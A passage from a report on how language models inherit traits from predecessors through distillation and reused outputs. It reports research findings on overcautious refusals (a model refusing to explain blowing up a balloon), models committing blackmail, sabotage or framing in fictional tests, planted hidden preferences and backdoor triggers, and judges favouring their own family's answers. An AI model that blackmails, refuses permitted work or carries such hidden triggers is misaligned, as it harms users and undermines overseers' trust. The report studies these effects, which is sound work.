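The second stage made the character more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to continue after the prompt "Tell me more". The researchers used a classifier to identify the intended persona in the continuation. Adding the self-written data raised the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. So training a model on its own expressions of a trait can strengthen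 that trait. This is useful when the developer chose the trait, but the procedure could also strengthen traits the developer did not choose.

The three models also grew more alike. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. Since GLM wrote the preferred answers for all three, the study can't separate the effect of the written statements from the effect of sharing a teacher. GLM also judged which traits the models had expressed.

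Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except with the malicious persona, whose statements called for misleading advice. Their summary is broadly fair, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 with both benign personas they tested.

### What Claude learned from Claude

Anthropic measured the instruction's effect with tests that tempt a model, acting on its own in a fictional scenario, to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

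They then sampled new responses with an added instruction and removed it before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly within established rules and to leave final decisions to people. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but with the instruction it also reasoned about its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave, as it often had without it. The difference remained when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. Sonnet 4 could learn little from the answers sampled without the instruction because it would have given most of them anyway.

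All of this training data resembled the test, but the researchers also built a set in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenario data. The model trained on it also did best in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Anthropic changed its methods.

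Claude wrote the advice under an instruction, then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on the first drafts instead gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than no training. The instruction had been enough for the scenarios but did little for the advice, so a developer can't assume that prompting its old model well will produce good data.

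The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 to write the dialogues because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. Choosing the author model by its behaviour as well as its ability is an obvious precaution, but it works only for faults the developer has already measured. The study doesn't show which other habits the data carried, though the student was also a version of Claude and would already have had most of them.

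### Matching probabilities

A sampled answer records one choice per token. The old model's weights hold much more, because at every position it gives a probability to each entry in its vocabulary, which in Beam's case has about 152,000. A developer can train the new model to match all of them. Let $q_t$ and $p_t$ be the teacher's and the student's distributions for token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens so far. If the teacher writes the text, the usual objective is

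$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\right]$$

Ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers has the same goal but uses less information, since it trains only on the tokens the teacher happened to pick.

In on-policy distillation the student writes, and the teacher scores each token of the student's text. The usual objective also swaps the two distributions:

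$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right]$$

Forward KL, the first form of the distance, gives most weight to tokens the teacher favours, while reverse KL, the second, gives most weight to those the student favours. Developers normally pair each form with a source of text as above, but Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* that the choice of KL is separate from the choice of where the text comes from.

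The gradient, which is the direction and strength of each training push, determines how forward and reverse KL affect a verbal tic. Suppose the teacher gives a word a 5% chance at some point in a sentence, the student gives it 0.1%, and the two otherwise agree. Forward KL pushes the word's raw score up with a strength of 0.049, while reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of 0.004, about a twelfth as much. If the student's and teacher's probabilities are swapped, forward KL pushes the score down with a strength of 0.049 and reverse KL with 0.188. Reverse KL is therefore good at removing habits the teacher lacks, but slow to add rare ones that only the teacher has.

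Reverse KL protects less against a teacher's verbal tic once the student has partly picked it up. If the student uses the word 2.5% of the time and the teacher 5%, the push toward the teacher's rate is 0.025 under SFT and 0.018 under reverse KL. Developers often run SFT on a teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, so the student may already use the word too often for reverse KL to keep the tic from growing.

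Matching probabilities also has practical requirements. It's simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, but a new base model may divide it differently. On-policy distillation needs the old model running throughout training, whereas a developer can store old answers and reuse them for years. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the two models also need compatible ways of reasoning.

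### Merging several teachers

On-policy distillation is attractive because it gives the student a signal at every token, whereas RL usually gives one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced Qwen's earlier finding that the method can match RL on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. Developers now use it to combine models they have trained for different purposes, as DeepSeek did with V4's specialist models.

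For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia took three teachers from earlier in the same model's training. The student wrote an answer, and its training signal for each token was

$$a_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a 40% chance and the teacher gave it 10%, $a_t$ is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. If the percentages are swapped, $a_t$ is +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. This version uses only tokens the student wrote, so training doesn't directly change the probability of a phrase the student never produces.

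After 52 steps of distillation, the model's creative writing score on the ArenaHard v2 benchmark had risen from 40.6 to 71.0. RL from human preferences took 160 steps to reach 71.2. But one of the teachers had already been through such RL, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train it. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint from which all the RL had started. Yang and colleagues used it because later stages could shorten the model's reasoning and hurt its mathematics. Using an old checkpoint as a teacher can restore abilities, and presumably also habits that later training was meant to remove.

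To merge Beam's two experts, Reflection first trained the student with SFT on both experts' training data and on answers the experts had written. This didn't bring the student up to their level, so Reflection added on-policy distillation with reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. In each step, the student wrote eight answers to each of 512 tasks. The experts' scores were the only reward. The agentic expert scored answers to coding, science and search tasks, the alignment expert scored those on conversation, safety and factual knowledge, and the two shared some of the remaining kinds of task.

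The merged model roughly matched both teachers and clearly inherited some of their behavior. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, the agentic expert scored 0.2, the alignment expert 10.7 and the merged model 11.3. The merged model inherited their caution less completely. During merging, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

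Reflection also tested whether the merged model switched between its teachers' behaviors depending on the kind of prompt. The model still reasoned well on hard problems placed inside ordinary conversations. But models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. A habit learned from one teacher can therefore stay tied to the kind of task that teacher supervised.

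### Which method passes on more of the manner

In the most direct comparison, Piskorz and colleagues distilled larger Llama and Qwen models into smaller ones from the same families, varying the source of the training text and the form of KL divergence in the loss. Students picked up less of the teacher's incidental style when they trained with reverse KL on text they had generated themselves (on-policy distillation).

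Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the opposite for hidden preferences. They trained small base models to favour a particular animal and used them as teachers in two ways. In the first, the teacher wrote sequences of numbers and the student learned them by SFT. In the second, the student continued passages of ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities with reverse KL. The second method passed on the preference more consistently and with less training, even though the researchers had screened the passages for mentions of the animal. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), planting a prompted teacher's bias in a student likewise took far fewer samples with on-policy distillation than with a fixed set of the teacher's outputs.

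These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Piskorz and colleagues gave the student full probabilities in every set-up. Tang and colleagues compared full probabilities with sampled tokens, using a different kind of text for each. A teacher's preference can affect the probabilities of words that are never sampled. In one of their experiments, the teacher placed words related to its animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Full probabilities therefore seem to reveal more about a teacher than its text does, while training on student-written text with reverse KL limits how much of the teacher's visible style the student picks up. The students in both studies were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

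Reverse KL can still pass on some of a teacher's manner. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, used it without any reward for correct answers and still passed a teacher's shorter reasoning on to a student. A student may never produce a teacher's pet phrase, but it already writes answers of varying lengths, so training can favour the shorter ones.

With on-policy distillation, the developer also can't read the predecessor's answers and delete those with too many apologies, because the predecessor only scores the student's text. It influences the student through the probabilities it assigns, which no one can check by reading. The developer can leave chosen words out of the loss, as Tang and colleagues did with the names of ten animals. This removed most of the transfer, but the student still picked up some of the teacher's preference when both had started from the same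 model.

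## How tone and verbal tics are passed on

A developer would like its next assistant to keep the old one's knowledge and drop its pet phrases, but counting words isn't enough to identify those phrases. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring although the context gives little reason for it. By this definition, "goblin" would probably be a tic if it kept appearing in answers about tax returns, but "hypertension" would not be one in an answer about blood pressure, which may need the word ten times.

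A common measure is how often a model uses a phrase divided by how often people use it in similar writing. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) calculated this from 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did, and some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often. The second figure may matter more to readers because people already use that sentence form often, whereas they use the name so rarely that even moderate use by a model produces an enormous ratio.

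Paech and colleagues also found that models from the same family overuse similar words, which differ from family to family. Inheriting word choices from a predecessor's outputs would produce this pattern, but so would shared pretraining text or shared scoring rules. The best-documented attempt to trace a tic to its source in a commercial assistant is OpenAI's April 2026 investigation of why its models kept mentioning goblins.

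### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this especially alarming at the time.

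A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and this time OpenAI found where the goblin mentions were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one named "Nerdy" was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

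The instruction explains some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It compared RL outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same problems that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet goblins were turning up without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. One possible explanation, which OpenAI doesn't offer, is that training raises the model's raw score for "goblin" by the same amount in every context, which multiplies the odds of the word by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the word appears in one Nerdy answer in 50 and one ordinary answer in 4,000. If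 both rates triple, goblins are still rare in ordinary answers, but ChatGPT writes 39 times as many ordinary answers as Nerdy ones.

OpenAI describes how the habit could then feed on itself:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the model's rollouts.
4. The developer uses rollouts as SFT data.
5. The model becomes even more comfortable producing the word.

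The first three steps can happen within a single model's training. The fourth can pass the habit to a successor, and the SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. It also removed the reward that favoured mentioning them and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

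Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction became public in a file that OpenAI posted on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. A prompt instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, so answers sampled without it could still carry the habit into the next model's training data.

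### What OpenAI showed and what it inferred

The evidence about the reward is fairly strong because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, but it is still correlational. The answers that mentioned goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, rather than because of the word itself. Either way, training on high-scoring answers would have made mentions of goblins more common. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher these answers scored.

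The habit also became more common in answers given without the Nerdy instruction, so it had spread beyond the condition in which the reward applied. That doesn't require reused data, because the same weights produce answers with and without the instruction.

The evidence for inheritance through SFT data is weaker. The words were in GPT-5.5's data and GPT-5.5 had the habit, as we would expect if it had inherited the habit from that data. But GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights. OpenAI says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic, especially if the developer reuses the outputs.

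A direct test would be to train GPT-5.5 twice, with and without the reused answers, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI has not reported doing this, but researchers have done similar experiments with small models.

### Fingerprints that survive rewriting

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) first tested how recognisable a model's writing is. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each one. It was right on 97.1% of answers it hadn't seen, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then altered the answers in different ways and trained a new classifier each time to see which features it needed.

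| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice is therefore enough to identify the model in most cases, even without grammar. ChatGPT's characteristic expressions included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude's included "according to" and "based on". But the paraphrase and translation results show that exact wording isn't necessary either. The models also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. Removing every "certainly" from the predecessor's answers would leave most of these identifying differences in place.

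Two further experiments tested whether SFT passes the fingerprint on. In the first, Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, they trained two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, each on answers from a different teacher. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

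In the second experiment, the students had the same base model and prompts, so the difference between them must have come from the teachers' answers. The goblin case lacks this control. In the first experiment, two models with different pretraining sounded much alike after SFT on the same answers, which is closer to the case of a successor with a new base model. Both experiments probably show stronger inheritance than a mixed commercial recipe would, because they used small models with no RL after SFT and gave each student only one source of answers.

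### Tracing a teacher by its sentence patterns

The SCOUT method looks for a teacher's habits in models that have had further training. It appears in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, the September 2026 study that found teachers' sentence patterns in their students. SCOUT requires only text from the student and from a list of possible teachers.

Software first labels each word by its part of speech, so that "let me check" and "let me see" both become verb, pronoun, verb. SCOUT counts every sequence of three, four or five labels in the first 2,000 characters of an answer. It averages each candidate teacher's counts over many prompts to build a profile of that teacher. SCOUT then discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates and measures how far each of the student's answers is from each profile.

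These distances aren't directly comparable, because some candidates write in such a common style that every model looks close to them. SCOUT corrects for this with the score

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

where $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between student $S$'s answer to prompt $i$ and teacher $T$'s profile, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to that prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances across all prompts. If the student is typically 0.30 from a teacher's profile, the other candidates average 0.40 and the spread is 0.05, the score is −2. The candidate with the lowest score is the likeliest teacher.

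Some of the most distinctive patterns are grammatical, such as the way OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third". Others come from stock phrases. All ten leading patterns for Qwen-3-8B came from variants of "let me", and those for Llama 3.3 70B came from headings such as "Step 1:". SCOUT therefore detects habits that a list of single words would miss, but it doesn't completely separate grammar from phrasing.

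The main test used two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and twelve public models that other groups had built from those two. Ten of the twelve had further training with rewards or self-play but no additional R1 answers, while the other two had trained on more of R1's outputs. SCOUT chose among ten candidates, including several Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3, using 200 prompts from each of four datasets.

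The researchers compared it with three other approaches. DistillDetect compares the student's token probabilities before and after it trained on the teacher's answers, so it needs a copy of the student saved before that training. PoS Templates trains a classifier on part-of-speech patterns in individual answers. In the third approach, a language model picks the candidate whose style is most similar to the student's. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method traced to R1.

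| Method | OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | s1 (mathematics) | OASST1 (conversation) | Dolly (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| PoS Templates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also traced both of DeepSeek's distilled models to R1, and correctly did not trace either of their original base models to it. R1's manner was therefore still detectable in ordinary conversation after a lot of later training, although most methods could find it only in mathematics.

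The conversational result depends heavily on SCOUT's settings. Without the correction for common styles, the same profiles identified only two of the twelve models on OASST1 and one on Dolly. Of the six values tested for the share of patterns discarded, SCOUT identified all twelve models on both conversational datasets only at 10% and 15%. At 25%, it identified only one model on OASST1. The mathematical results held at every value.

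Controlled experiments make it less likely that the result was due to chance. The researchers trained two sets of small students, 19 in each, on known teachers. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of the 19 students in the mathematical set and 15 of the 19 in the conversational set. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT never accepted a wrong one. Differences in answer length or sampling settings didn't explain the results.

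The patterns also survived in thirteen other public series of checkpoints, including two from Olmo 3. They appeared after SFT on the teacher's answers and remained detectable at every later checkpoint, most of which followed preference training or RL. SFT on a different teacher's answers had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained students on 800 answers from a second teacher, SCOUT identified the new teacher in all 36 cases after the first 200. In a separate experiment with 1,000 new answers, they removed the second teacher from the list after training, and SCOUT identified the first teacher no more often than chance.

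SCOUT has a more serious limitation for anyone studying a single developer's line of models. With the original ten candidates, it identified R1 as the teacher of seven models trained on R1's answers. When the researchers added the other six models as candidates, it picked R1 for only one of the seven. DistillDetect, which had the earlier checkpoints, still picked R1 for six. SCOUT can show that a model learned from R1 or something very like it, but successive assistants from one developer may be just as hard to separate, and text alone may not be enough to identify which release was the teacher.

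### Counting tics from one version to the next

The most direct evidence from a commercial model line would be a count of the same tics in each successive version. OpenAI's goblin figures are a rare example, but they cover only a few words. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' current models as of October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

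Much of what Wu and colleagues found was users' impressions. One user thought Claude Opus 5.5 had lost the roundabout prose and habitual terms of Opus 5. Users of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash complained of coined expressions and odd syntax. Some blamed distillation, but Wu and colleagues treat that explanation as speculation. Developers also work on style between releases. Anthropic said it had addressed complaints about jargon in Opus 5.5, and OpenAI described similar work on stock terms in two of its GPT-6 models. A new model that lacks its predecessor's tic may therefore have inherited it and then lost it in later training.

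Wu and colleagues propose a fairer way to count verbal tics, though they collected no new model answers. Researchers would give each model the same tasks, then record the share of answers that contain each pattern and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. OpenAI's frogs would raise the first figure but mostly not the second. The researchers would also report answer length, because longer answers have more room for tics, and choose the patterns from a separate sample. Exact dates also matter because a developer can replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did in September 2026.

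### Judges that prefer a familiar style

When the predecessor also judges the answers, selection favours its style only if it gives that style higher scores. Several studies have tested whether models score their own style higher.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how models judge other models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. The bias score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If both judges are equally biased, a score of 20% means each gives its own student 60% of the wins.

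With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen 2.5 14B gave similar results, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The bias was large in two of the three pairings and near zero in the third. If half the answers in a pool came from each teacher, and the judge kept the one it preferred from each pair of answers, a bias of 23.6% would raise the share of the judge's own answers from 50% to about 56% in one round.

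Li and colleagues also tested other relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between writer and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
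| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows most closely resemble a series of assistants, each trained on its predecessor's outputs. A model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for another model, and the judge favoured that second model almost as strongly as one trained directly on its answers.

The judges were responding at least partly to style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, which lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. (The baseline was different because Gemini 2.0 had replaced the older judge.) Removing formatting features lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. But judges asked to recognise their own students' answers did no better than guessing, so a developer can't rely on a judge to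 identify the answers it may be biased towards.

Students gained much more of this advantage when the teachers wrote the training answers than when they only judged them. The score was 23.6% after SFT on the teachers' own answers, but 5.2% after DPO on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers. A predecessor that only judges answers therefore probably passes on less of its manner than one that writes the data.

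Familiarity may explain much of judges' bias towards answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and never had a judge score its own answers. To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family supported them by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did, and allowing for human ratings of quality didn't reduce the effect. On average, judges also gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Allowing for this difference shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the bias.

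If familiarity is the cause, a predecessor is likely to favour its successor, because SFT trains the successor to write what the predecessor would have written. For example, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge image descriptions, found that the older LLaVA-1.5-13B tended to favour later models in the LLaVA line.

Other studies disagree about how general such biases are. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher, by an average of 1.22 places, than the other judges did. Even the judges that wrote some of the weakest answers did this. But *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small family effects in both directions: 3.8 points in favour for Gemma, 2.6 in favour for Llama and 2.8 against for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026)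 found no significant effect for any of the three families it tested.

The widest comparison, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), covered 20 models. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias either way. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-strongest bias towards its own answers, while an earlier DeepSeek model, V3-0324, had almost none. A developer that uses its old assistant as a judge therefore has to measure the bias of that release, and measure again when it switches to a newer one.

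## How refusal habits and sycophancy are passed on

A needless refusal is worse than a verbal tic that makes an answer tiresome to read, because the user gets no answer. Refusals are fairly easy to find in training data because they are short and use stock wording. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is much harder to find because a sycophantic answer often looks like a good one.

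### How refusals get into the data

Developers deliberately put many refusals into SFT data by pairing harmful requests with answers that decline them. Generating these answers with the predecessor is convenient because it has already learned the developer's safety policy. Safety examples are usually a small part of the mixture. *FalseReject* (2025), which introduced a dataset for reducing needless refusals, used about 1,300 safety examples with 12,000 general ones.

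Other refusals enter the training data by accident, when the predecessor declines an ordinary request and no check catches it. A program that checks mathematical answers would reject a refusal, but there is no such test for responses to requests for advice or fiction. A refusal is polite and grammatical and usually makes no false claims, so an annotator who checks only for accuracy has no reason to reject it. A reward model trained to prefer safe answers may score it highly.

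Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares the original answers to 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data with new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 210 prompts, at least one of the two answers was a refusal. Of these, 89 came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 121 from elsewhere in the mixture. The paper doesn't report how many of the refusals were mistakes.

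Open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM trained on ChatGPT's answers, and so learned when ChatGPT refused and how it worded its refusals. In 2023, mistaken refusals were common enough that people began deleting them from the training data. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Hartford gives an example from WizardLM's data. The prompt is to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotes about success. In the recorded answer, ChatGPT declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage", although the request is only a word puzzle.

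Hartford ran a script over the dataset to remove as many refusals and "biased" answers as possible, then trained LLaMA 7B on the rest with WizardLM's original procedure. Hartford found the resulting model much more compliant but gives no refusal rates. As Hartford intended, the script removed justified refusals along with mistaken ones, so a company that wants its assistant to decline some requests can't use this method. Meta's cap on phrases like "I'm sorry" in Llama 3's data was milder, because it left some apologetic answers for the model to learn from.

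### Balloons and houses

Training on even a few hundred refusals can make a model refuse far more requests than those examples cover, including harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. Their Llama 3.1 8B model then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that this could cause harm or damage. The request shares most of its words with "How do I blow up a house?", which does deserve a refusal.

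Kim and Kim suspected that the cause was the stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They kept the requests the same and rewrote the refusals by moving the opening, removing it, or removing the reasons that followed. They tested the models on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest-Safe and OKTest) and on harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows how often the Llama model complied.

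| What the refusals in training contained | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Reasons, then the stock phrase at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe and left compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests unchanged. On a second harmful set, compliance rose from 2% to 6%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with compliance on XSTest-Safe rising from 49% to 75%.

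The SFT loss may explain this. When hundreds of refusals begin with the same words, training repeatedly raises the probability of those words at the start of an answer. The model can predict them from surface features of the request, such as the phrase "blow up", because it has seen few harmless requests with similar wording. To predict the reasons for refusing, it has to take more account of what the user wants. A predecessor's usual way of refusing therefore also affects which requests its successor refuses.

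Refusals made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's data, compared with about 2% of the prompts in Google DeepMind's sample. But even a small share can pass on the habit if the examples concentrate on one subject. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* trained a Llama 3.2 3B base model on 20,000 answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model that often refuses questions about subjects such as Tiananmen or repeats the government's claims. Almost none of the prompts concerned China, yet in a test on such subjects the Llama model went from denying about 1% of the documented facts to about 35%. Adding Qwen's answers to 660 prompts about China, about 3% of the data, raised the figure to 48%, roughly Qwen's own level. When Gemma 3 27B, a franker model, answered those 660 prompts instead, the figure was about 5%.

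Refusal examples may also influence behaviour unrelated to refusing. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on the original Olmo answers, but used Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for the 89 WildGuardMix prompts. The model then committed blackmail more often in a fictional test scenario, though the test results were noisy.

### How much caution students take over

To measure inherited refusal directly, a study would compare the students of two teachers that differ only in how readily they refuse. Most studies of distilled models lack such a pair. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But they refused only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where refusing made sense. Distillation clearly changed which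 questions these models refused, but without the teachers' own refusal rates, we can't tell how much of the change was inherited.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, did build matched teachers, although theirs differed in a related trait. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them, using 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. Both copies and the original model then answered the same science and technology questions. Tang and Yen trained smaller models on only the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. The test put each model in charge of an operation and made it choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

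| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Student: Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Student: Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students became much more like their teachers, even though one of them came from a different model family. A successor can therefore pick up its predecessor's carelessness from correct answers to technical questions. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers built from a Mistral model.

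Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests, but the teachers differed too little for the experiment to show whether students inherit refusal. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied 5.5% of the time and the harm-avoiding one 5%.

Refusals that depend on a rare trigger seem to transfer poorly through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse nearly every time a particular trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' sampled answers inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit substantially more. Developers who sample answers to ordinary prompts may therefore fail to pass on a refusal habit that appears only in unusual circumstances. This is useful if the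 habit is a fault, but it could also leave the new model without a safeguard.

Judging from Hartford's account and Kim and Kim's balloon answer, students very likely reuse their teachers' exact refusal phrases, but none of these sources measures how often.

SFT may strongly affect refusals in commercial models. In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind trained the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT alone and compared them with the released versions. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, including how often they refused harmless requests that look harmful and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. Pretraining and SFT therefore seem to determine most of this behaviour in Gemini, so the source of the SFT answers matters. The researchers warn against assuming that the same holds for other model families.

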